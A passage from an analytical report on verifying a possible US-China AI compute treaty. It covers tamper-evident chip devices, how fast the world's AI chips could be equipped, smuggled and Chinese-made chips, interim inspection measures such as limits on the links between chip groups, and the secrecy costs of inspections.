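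The required standard may also be lower than the sceptics assume. If tamper-evident hardware is enough, as Ansari argues, a device can pass a red team's test even if the team breaks in, as long as the break-in leaves a trace. That would lower the failure rate in the table, and the failure rate affects the total time more than the length of each repair does.

These replies answer the warhead case better than the encryption contests. Nothing suggests that more money would have exposed SIKE's flaw on schedule, since someone had to think of the right mathematics. Crash programmes have also succeeded mainly where the government paying for the work could judge the result for itself. The US government knew that a vaccine worked when the trial data came in. A treaty device must also satisfy the rival, whose experts may have real doubts and whose leaders may find it useful to feign them. Emergency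 funding from one government does not solve that problem. A shared fear might, because a leader who thinks the alternative is worse can accept a device that the experts still doubt. Estimates of engineering time cannot predict when a leader will do so.

### Whether AI shortens or lengthens the wait

AI could speed up much of the checking. Formal verification is slow mainly because it needs so much expert labour, and Baker and colleagues expect progress in AI to reduce that labour and extend the method to larger designs. This is the most promising use of AI between rivals, because neither side has to trust the AI that wrote a proof if a short program that both governments have read can check each step. The proof covers only the design as written, though, and doesn't show whether an attacker can drill through the enclosure or whether the factory built something else.

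AI could also compare microscope images and search disclosed designs for flaws. In their 2026 results on chip images, Dorschel and colleagues caught every change that earlier software had missed, using a fixed calculation and no machine learning, so there was plenty of room for better analysis. But no program can tell two cells apart from an image in which they look identical. AI also can't do much to shorten the months a factory needs to make a chip, or the year it takes to measure the false-alarm rate of a thousand sealed boxes.

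The same study also supports the pessimists. In the 2023 experiment, the red team picked its replacement cells more or less at random. Three years later, researchers could rank every pair of cells in a library by how alike they look. Designers can use that ranking to avoid lookalike cells, but saboteurs can also use it to choose which cells to swap. AI that can analyze circuits would let more attackers do this, and would help them look for faults in a device they already have in the laboratory.

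A device's hardware stays the same after it is made, while the tools for attacking it keep improving. A device that passes testing in 2029 has to withstand whatever attacks the monitored state can use in 2034. Governments would probably want to repeat the red-team tests whenever AI improved substantially, so approval would have to expire and be renewed.

In the table of testing times, testing takes 18 months on average if the hardware has an even chance of failing each test and each repair takes six months. If AI halved the length of every attack and every repair, the average would fall to nine months. If AI also made attackers good enough to find a serious flaw three times in four, the average would rise to 21 months, three more than without AI. Anyone who expects AI to bring the date forward must therefore believe it will help designers remove flaws before the test at least as much as it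 helps attackers find them.

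## How long it takes to equip the world's AI chips

When a verification device passes its last test, no working data centre will have one yet. Every chip in use at that point could still do work that the verifier can't see, so the two governments must deal with those chips before they can call the treaty verified. Published estimates of how long this will take range from about one year to five, mostly because they cover different sets of chips.

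The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Some chips are much faster than others, so analysts usually count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100.

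By that measure the world total at the end of 2025 was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running, assuming three months between sale and operation. World capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace the total would be roughly 50 million at the end of 2026, though most of Epoch's own ranges span about a factor of two.

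### The equipped share

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip carries the device, that no old chip retires, and that total compute grows by a factor g each year. If total compute on that date is 1, then t years later it is g^t. The old chips still account for 1, which gives:

equipped share = 1 − g^(−t)

If compute doubles every year and all new chips are equipped, total compute after three years is 8 times the starting amount, and equipped chips provide 7/8 of it, or 87.5 per cent. If compute triples every year, the equipped share reaches 89 per cent after two years.

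The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the equipped share passes 50 per cent after nine months. It reaches 60 per cent after one year, 84 per cent after two, 94 per cent after three and 97 per cent after four.

These are shares of computing power, and the share of chips rises more slowly. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year, so when compute grows 2.5 times, the number of chips grows only about 1.6 times. After three years, 94 per cent of the compute would have the device but only about 74 per cent of the chips, so about one in four chips that an inspector picked at random would lack it.

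The formula also assumes that chip makers switch every product on the same day. If only half of the chips sold in the first year had the device, the equipped share at the end of that year would be 30 per cent instead of 60, and the stock of unequipped chips would have grown by 75 per cent over the year.

### Which chips each published time counts

| Published time | Which chips it counts | What it leaves out |
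| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart: more than a year | New chips, until they are a large part of the world's compute | The old chips |
| Scher and Thiergart: about a year | Existing chips, fitted with a simple device that is ready for production | Chips whose owners hide them or refuse |
| CNAS, repeated by Ansari: 4 years | New chips, until the device is "sufficiently widespread" | The old chips, and any definition of "sufficiently" |
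| The longest published forecast: 3 to 5 years | Chips at major data centres, which new ones replace | Smaller sites |

At the current rate of growth, the estimates in the first and third rows are nearly consistent. New chips would hold 60 per cent of the world's compute after one year, already a large share, and 97 per cent after four. If growth slowed to 1.65 times a year, they would still hold 87 per cent after four years. Ansari does not say what share he considers enough, so his four years could describe the same process as Scher and Thiergart's one year, but at a later stage.

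Leading chips are also used to train frontier models for about four years. According to Epoch AI, the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. An estimate based on waiting for old chips to leave frontier training will therefore be about four years, though the chips keep working after that.

The forecaster assumed that world compute grows by a factor of 1.65 a year. At that rate, factories need 1.4 years to make as much new compute as already exists. The rest of the 3 to 5 years allows for slower production, delivery and installation. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, factories would need nine months. An optimist could cite recent growth to shorten the estimate considerably, but only if data centre owners used the new chips to replace old ones, and at present they mostly add new chips and keep the old.

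### Why a high share is not enough

The reference agreement limits a training run to a fixed number of operations. To cheat, a state needs enough unequipped chips to exceed that number, no matter how many chips elsewhere are equipped.

A banned run of 10^27 operations, ten times the limit used in the licence example, would need about 257,000 H100s training for 90 days. This assumes each chip runs at half its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and so does about 3.9 × 10^21 operations in that time. The world's largest AI data centre in June 2025 had close to that capacity, at 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count.

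Suppose that every chip sold from January 2027 carries a perfect device. Three years later the world would have about 780 million H100-equivalents, and 94 per cent would be equipped. The 50 million older ones without it could carry out 194 of these banned runs at the same time.

About 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. That would put about 5 million of the 50 million old chips there, and the banned run would need about one in 20 of them. To slow the run a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart want, the verifier would have to account for all but about 2,600 of the 5 million, or all but one in 2,000. Better algorithms would make this harder every year.

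A treaty could instead set its limit relative to the frontier, for example by banning only runs larger than any the old chips could manage together. The old chips could not then be used to break the limit, but a limit that high would also permit almost everything the two governments wanted to prevent.

### Replacing, retrofitting and locking up old chips

| Route | Time once the device is ready | Access the verifier needs |
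| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace old chips with equipped ones | Nine months of world production at the least, 3 to 5 years in the longest forecast | Proof of what happened to the old chips |
| Retrofit old chips | About a year in an emergency | Every server, at least once |
| Lock up old chips in guarded sites | Inspections could start at once | The sites, for as long as the chips exist |
| Destroy old chips | No published estimate | The place of destruction, once |

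Replacing chips is the easiest option for the device's designers but requires the most manufacturing. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and three companies make nearly all of the kind that AI chips use. If governments reserved nine months of output for replacement, AI companies would get no additional compute in that time. The companies would object, but governments that had just agreed to restrain AI development might accept the pause.

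Replacement also fails if the old chips stay in use elsewhere. A company that receives new chips will want to sell its old ones, and a state that plans to cheat would be a natural buyer. Ansari compares a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction with the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for uranium and plutonium. Without such a register, replacing chips could increase the number of unmonitored ones.

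Retrofitting avoids this problem because the chips stay where they are. The labour is manageable, since 1,250 pairs of technicians could seal 20 million chips in a working year if each pair sealed one eight-chip server an hour. The variety of hardware is a bigger obstacle, because a device has to fit the server around each kind of AI chip, and Epoch AI has data on more than 180 kinds. A programme would start with the few recent kinds that provide most of the compute. With total compute growing 2.5 times a year, chips more than two years old provide only 16 per cent of it. At the end of 2026, that would still be 8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 31 of the banned runs.

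Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so Washington could arrange the largest part of its retrofit with five companies. China's verifiers would still have to see inside those companies' servers, or at least check the seals afterwards, because a technician working for the monitored state could alter a chip before enclosing it. American verifiers would need the same access in China. Scher and Thiergart allow a year for production and fitting, which assumes that both governments have already agreed to this access.

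Chips too old or too unusual to retrofit would have to be destroyed or kept under guard. Owners who are short of electricity may not mind giving up old chips, because newer ones are more efficient. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. A government with a secret programme would care much less about the electricity bill, so old chips may still be useful to it after companies stop wanting them.

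A crash programme could fit devices to new chips at the factory, retrofit existing chips of recent kinds and collect the rest, all at the same time. It would then take as long as the slowest of the three, probably the retrofit, so adding their times together would overestimate the total.

Distributed training adds to the work because verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Just over 50 sites with 5,000 chips each would be enough for the banned run if the state could make them work together efficiently.

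### Chips that nobody has registered

All these routes begin with a list of chips, and no such list exists for smuggled chips. Tavenner, in her interview with Feldgoise about CSET's report, cited an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the closest match, a central estimate of 466,000 chips with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1.1 million. Epoch also cites a ChinaTalk analyst's figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. Many of the smuggled chips are newer than the H100, so Epoch's 466,000 chips amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

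Epoch made the estimate in two ways and combined them. The first began with allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. The increase is mostly a judgement. Epoch assumed that the public cases cover between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling, with a median of 25, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

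For the second method, Epoch followed an earlier CNAS estimate and multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The data behind this are thin. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. The two methods give roughly the same result, but both rest on little evidence.

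Trade records offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips on that one route.

Smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, but the absolute number matters to the verifier. If a state could bring 660,000 H100-equivalents together, it could finish the banned run in about 35 days. Even with the low estimate of 290,000, it could finish in 80 days. The low and high estimates differ by about 1.3 million, five times the number needed for the run, so the verifier could never use American sales records to confirm that China had declared all its chips.

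It would be difficult for Beijing to use these chips in secret, though. One dealer told a reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A government that collected a quarter of a million chips in lots of 300 would have to approach more than 800 owners, any of whom might talk. Larger schemes would be more useful to a state that cheats. American prosecutors allege, for example, that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of hardware to a company that sent much of it on to China.

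China can find smuggled chips within its borders much more easily than the United States can. Selling them isn't illegal there, so dealers have customers and photographs of their stock, and some advertise online. A treaty could offer an amnesty, in which owners register smuggled chips and the United States agrees not to punish them for the smuggling. The United States might refuse, because this would reward people for breaking American law, but without an amnesty the chips would be left off the list.

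Chips that China makes itself pose a different problem, because the maker, unlike the verifier, knows exactly how many there are. Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They come from a separate manufacturing chain, which Huawei turned to after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all other advanced AI chips. Even if Western governments put a device into every chip TSMC makes, the Ascend chips would lack it. Beijing would have to order Huawei to add one, engineers would have to adapt the design to Huawei's servers, and American inspectors would need a way to count what the Chinese factories produce.

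There are still fairly few Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But if Chinese-made chips made up just 1 per cent of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, they could carry out the banned run almost twice over.

A treaty between the United States and China would also not bind the countries that host the rest of the world's chips. The United States has received 72 per cent of compute and China 10 per cent, which leaves 18 per cent in other countries, or about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The agreement would therefore have to cover each state's use of foreign chips, and the host countries would have to let someone check.

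### What each year of delay costs

The stock of chips without the device keeps growing until every new chip carries one. The table starts from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and compares slower growth with growth at the recent pace.

| Every new chip carries the device from | Old stock if compute grows 1.5 times a year | Old stock if it grows 2.5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
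| January 2027 | 50 million | 50 million |
| January 2028 | 75 million | 125 million |
| January 2029 | 113 million | 313 million |
| January 2031 | 253 million | 1,950 million |

The last figure in the table is probably too high, because power companies are unlikely to add capacity fast enough. Chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so if compute grows 2.5 times in a year, it needs about 1.8 times as much electricity. AI data centres already had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, and four more years of that growth would multiply their electricity needs by about ten.

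Delay also raises the cost of replacing the chips. An H100 cost $34,000 when Nvidia released it in 2022, and the computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, so the same computing power should cost about $11,000 at the end of 2026. Replacing 50 million H100-equivalents would then cost about $560 billion for the chips alone. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that cost roughly doubles to $1.1 trillion after one year and reaches $2 trillion after two. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the cost rises by about 14 per cent a year. Retrofitting would also become more expensive, because the number of chips to equip would grow about 1.6-fold a year at the recent pace.

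### Whether the supply-chain window is closing

A government that wanted a device in nearly every new AI chip could currently come close by persuading a handful of companies. TSMC makes nearly all the leading-edge chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their smallest features. Ansari argues that this concentration makes it practical to build controls into the hardware, but that the concentration is eroding and may last only about as long as the controls would take to develop and spread. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also warn that the time for effective action may run out within a few years.

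Ansari's warning is about where companies make chips, while Al Ramiah and colleagues base theirs on a forecast that AI developers could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is wrong, only Al Ramiah and colleagues' deadline changes.

The evidence suggests that the concentration of chip manufacturing will change slowly. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because export controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips in bulk and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but these don't add another company that governments would have to persuade. The concentration could well last through a four-year development programme that began soon, but it is much less certain to last through four more years of deployment.

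How much Huawei's growth matters depends on whether China agrees to the controls. If it refuses, allied governments could impose them only while Chinese companies keep buying chips that the allies can influence, and each Ascend chip weakens that plan. Under the reference agreement, Beijing would order its own companies to add the device, so a larger Huawei would give inspectors more factories to count but would not weaken control.

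The old stock is growing much faster than Chinese chip making is catching up, which affects an agreed treaty as much as an imposed one. Al Ramiah and colleagues include limits on chip production among their proposals. If governments held the growth of compute to 1.2 times a year for two years while engineers finished the device, the old stock would reach 72 million H100-equivalents, rather than 313 million at the recent pace. The equipped share would then rise slowly, to only 42 per cent after three more years at the same growth, but there would be about 240 million fewer unequipped H100-equivalents to replace, retrofit or guard.

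## What inspectors can verify before the hardware is ready

Governments could start guarding chips before anyone has built a device to attach to them. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, count the chips and trace the cables doesn't need signed messages from a chip whose key may have leaked. If they are right, letting inspectors in would avoid most of the years spent designing, testing and installing hardware.

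Inspectors could read all the code that runs on the chips without new research, but neither government would allow it. Switching the chips off would expose no secrets, and inspectors could confirm the shutdown with a power meter, but it would also stop all the chips' useful work. The practical options fall between these extremes.

### Measures that need few new inventions

Scher and Thiergart's times assume an emergency effort by both governments.

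| Measure | Time to set up | What it establishes | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Who claims to hold which chips, and where | Chips nobody declares |
| Chip counts | Under 1 year | The declared chips are present | What the chips are doing |
| Cameras inside the site | Uses equipment that is already standard | Nobody is moving or altering the chips | Changes made in software |
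| Jointly monitored gates | Under 2 years | No chips leave or arrive unrecorded | Chips that were never at the site |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 or 2 years | The groups can't easily train one model together | Work that fits inside one group |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | What staff know and will tell | Small, loyal teams |

Starting the register is easy, but completing it would require the owners of millions of chips already sold to come forward. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the register may also need to include data centres with no AI chips, since an owner could install some later. One possible threshold is a power draw of a megawatt, roughly enough for 1,000 H100s. Thousands of sites would qualify, possibly tens of thousands.

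Data centres already have security cameras, so the main change would be who controls them. Inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips. At the gates, joint teams would record everything that enters or leaves, much as American inspectors did at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart think ordinary fences and cameras would be good enough if both governments could monitor them.

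Inspection is easier with fewer sites to watch. They recommend moving AI chips into a few data centres, away from other computers and military bases, and estimate that the separation would take one to two years.

### Slowing the links between chips

Counting chips and watching gates shows where the chips are, but not whether they are training a banned model. Scher and Thiergart's most promising near-term way to check relies on the different communication needs of training a model and running a finished one. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange corrections to all of its weights, while chips answering users' questions mostly need to receive and send text.

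In standard training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, a group of 128 chips would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second to the other groups. The same group would need about 85 kilobytes a second to answer questions with the model, some 1.5 million times less.

A cheating state would use methods that need less communication than standard training. In published experiments, groups of chips have exchanged corrections about 100 times less often, and other researchers have compressed the corrections about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assume that the two savings multiply, which reduces the required bandwidth to about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still leave enough bandwidth for text but would make the training about 105 times slower, just meeting their target of a hundredfold slowdown.

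In practice the limit could work like this:

1. The operator wires the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group.
2. Each group's connection to the outside goes through a switch with a slow and a fast setting.
3. Inspectors check the switches and cables on visits, and cameras watch them in between.
4. The operator may use the fast setting briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours, to load new models. At the slow speed, loading a model the size of Llama would take about 75 days.

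The brief fast periods would help a cheating state only a little. A group could run nearly 28,000 training steps in 48 hours, but in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite, groups worked separately for up to 500 steps before exchanging results.

Unusually, this measure never requires inspectors to see the code, the data or the model. It also doesn't depend on honest declarations, so padding a declared job with extra chip time gains the state nothing. But it might make permitted models that produce images or video too slow to use, and the limits would have to change as training methods improved.

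This measure would take less than a year according to the paper's summary table, and less than two according to its longer analysis. The longer estimate is safer for planning because it allows time for new switches that an inspector can easily check. Unplugging cables would work sooner but be clumsy to maintain.

### A declared site with 100,000 chips

Suppose the monitored state declares a site with 100,000 H100s, and the agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^26 operations. At half their peak speed, the chips could reach that limit in about 23 days.

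Visits every three months would therefore be nearly useless on their own. The state could rewire the site the day after inspectors left, finish the run and restore the cables about two months before the next visit. The site also has to be monitored between visits, so Scher and Thiergart add cameras and gates where routine inspections might be too infrequent.

Inspectors begin by counting chips, and they can check a random sample instead of every one. A sample of 500 would have a better than 99 per cent chance of exposing a gap if 1,000 chips were missing. If only 100 were missing, the chance would be 39 per cent, but 100 chips would take more than 60 years to reach the limit. Because a state can forge serial numbers, inspectors would also want each sampled chip to complete a test calculation. At five minutes a chip, the whole check would take one inspector about 42 hours.

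Inspectors then cap the speed of the connections between the site's roughly 780 groups of 128 chips. One group working alone would need about 50 years to reach the limit. All the groups working together over the slow links would need more than six years, compared with 23 days without the cap.

Finally, inspectors can monitor the site. If 3 per cent of the chips fail each year, about eight a day leave for repair or disposal, and the gate staff must record each one and its replacement. Inspectors could also record the site's power use while they confirm that the chips are running approved code, and check again if later readings differ from this pattern. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than two years to set up, but inspectors would need to see the code at least once, and again whenever the workload changed substantially.

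A covert training run could still escape notice. The state might hide an extra connection between groups. A link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for a group to join a training run, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The state could also use existing models to write training material for a smaller training run. The link limits would not stop this, because they allow models to write text. It would break the agreement only if the two governments had agreed to count it.

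The state might also comply at this site and train somewhere else. The inspectors would then correctly report that all 100,000 chips were being used as declared.

Even a perfect inspection regime gives little more than warning. If the state expelled the inspectors and reconnected the groups, it could finish the run about three weeks later. A rival would have to notice, decide and respond within that time. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that limits built from cables and switches are easy to reverse, but think this might make governments more willing to accept the limits.

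### Asking the people who know

Running a hidden site takes people, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to gather evidence from people, none of which needs new technology: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. They consider each one independent enough of the others, and of the hardware, to provide its own evidence of compliance.

A whistleblower programme needs a reporting channel that the state can't monitor and a safe place for whistleblowers to go afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteed asylum. Baker and colleagues point out that how well such a programme works depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a hidden run and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would do so. If only 20 knew, the chance would be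 18 per cent, and it could be much lower because a government would choose those 20 carefully.

Interviews can reach people who would never come forward on their own. Inspectors would question engineers separately, preferably in a neutral country, and look for contradictions between their accounts. Staff could defeat this by rehearsing the same story. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

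Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission, but their findings are harder to use because third parties can't easily check them. Satellites can spot a new data centre but are unlikely to show whether it has AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think searching for hidden sites might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips were a concern. A site with 5,000 chips would be much harder to find and could reach the limit in about 15 months.

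People are therefore most useful for checking whether another site exists, which site inspections can't do. Putting a number on their reliability would be unwise. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three methods as unclear, though they think states could set them up with relatively little preparation.

### Why seals and visits might be enough

Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware may be enough for a treaty if inspectors can visit. He says a government laboratory could alter the circuits of an individual chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. A state that tampers with its chips should therefore expect inspectors to find evidence of it.

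The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he takes as his model, checks a country's accounts of its nuclear material against inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A verifier of AI chips could similarly check the chip register against counts, camera recordings and power readings. To hide a run, the state would have to make all these records agree.

Accepting this standard could save time. Engineers would no longer have to design an enclosure that can destroy the chip. False alarms would matter less, because each would prompt an inspector's visit instead of destroying a chip. Testing could also be shorter, since fewer break-ins would count as failures. If the chance of failing each test fell from three in four to one in two, the average testing time, including six-month repairs, would fall from 42 months to 18.

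Starting inspections while engineers were still working on the sealed devices would save the most time. The devices would later reduce how much inspectors had to see, but the treaty could take effect once the registers, counts, cameras and link limits were ready. By Scher and Thiergart's estimates, that would take about two years of emergency effort.

Ansari doesn't go this far. He rates inspections as deployable today, but he thinks a multilateral treaty also needs on-chip metering and proof-of-training, and he puts the full set at six to eight years or more. The shorter wait is possible only if governments accept a rule that inspectors can check without those tools, such as the link limits.

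The word "deployable" also covers measures that differ widely in difficulty. Ansari cites a four-level scale for auditing AI developers whose top level includes surprise inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. The people who proposed the scale call its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could start visiting data centres soon, but finding what a determined government has hidden from them would be harder.

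Ansari himself lists weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. Nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, but chips don't. The Agency works only with the consent of the countries it inspects, and its system took decades to build and still has gaps. He also thinks the most serious thing a government could do is plant a backdoor during manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. An intact seal would be no evidence against a backdoor, because the backdoor would already be there when inspectors applied the seal.

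### What else the inspectors would learn

Sceptics accept that inspections work but doubt that rival governments would allow enough of them. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence and foreign policy magazine, makes this argument about a US-China agreement that closely resembles the reference agreement.

The article starts with the dispute of early 1963 over a complete nuclear test ban, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. An inspection could help settle whether a tremor was a test or an earthquake, but it was also a chance to spy.

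Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and neither came from seismology. Suppose that instruments detected 50 suspicious tremors in a year, that one of them was a secret test, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. No calculation can show that 14 per cent is enough and 6 per cent is not. The governments never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

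A compute treaty would need similar numbers, such as how many visits a year, how much notice and how many chips to sample. Better instruments might narrow the range of reasonable numbers, but they wouldn't determine exact values.

The article explains why AI may be harder to inspect than missiles, drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares fixed missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, immobile and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold valuable commercial secrets. An AI data centre is easy to recognise, like a silo, because of its size and power use. But like a fermenter, it can have both civilian and military uses, since the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

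Records that help inspectors catch a cheat therefore reveal more than whether the state is cheating. At the site with 100,000 chips, the gate log that would expose smuggling also shows how often the chips fail, and so how reliable the country's computing is. Power readings that confirm the approved work could also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments. With enough of these records, a rival could estimate how quickly the state could mobilise its computing in a crisis.

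AI good enough to find a hidden training run in a set of records can also find military and commercial secrets in them. The monitored state might respond by releasing less, which leaves the verifier with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand more inspections. The state also has to consider what a rival could learn by using future AI systems to analyze the records it hands over today.

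Scher and Thiergart would reply partly that AI secrets don't last. They suggest that inspectors who have seen sensitive code could live at the site and have limited contact with home, because what they know may be out of date within months or a couple of years. This is a good answer for training methods, which change quickly, but a weaker one for the location, capacity and weak points of a country's data centres, information a rival could still use in a war years later. Keeping AI sites separate from military bases would protect only some of that information.

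The article proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A jointly run body would receive narrow reports on chip use and ask for access only when something looked wrong. The article describes the idea that this could work against a government as still conjecture. Among existing proposals, link limits come closest to this design, since a camera pointed at a switch reveals very little about the computing work being done.

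Some governments would refuse inspections for reasons other than secrecy. The article assumes that both states want early warning of each other's progress. A government that expects its lead in AI to become permanent would lose by giving that warning, so no inspection design would persuade it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. That would help after a state had signed, but it would give a doubtful government another reason not to sign.

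The two governments' statements in 2026 give little indication of whether either would admit the other's inspectors to its AI sites. No treaty talks have been announced, so neither has had to take a position. The reported results of their September and November meetings would not give foreign staff access to any data centre, and Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes an early American offer of access unlikely.

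The closest thing to on-site checking so far is between sellers and buyers. The Chip Security Act would let American officials accept audits at foreign customers' sites, and Nvidia says it will keep checking its customers after delivery. A seller can insist on such checks, but a Chinese inspector would not have the same leverage over the owner of a data centre in Texas.
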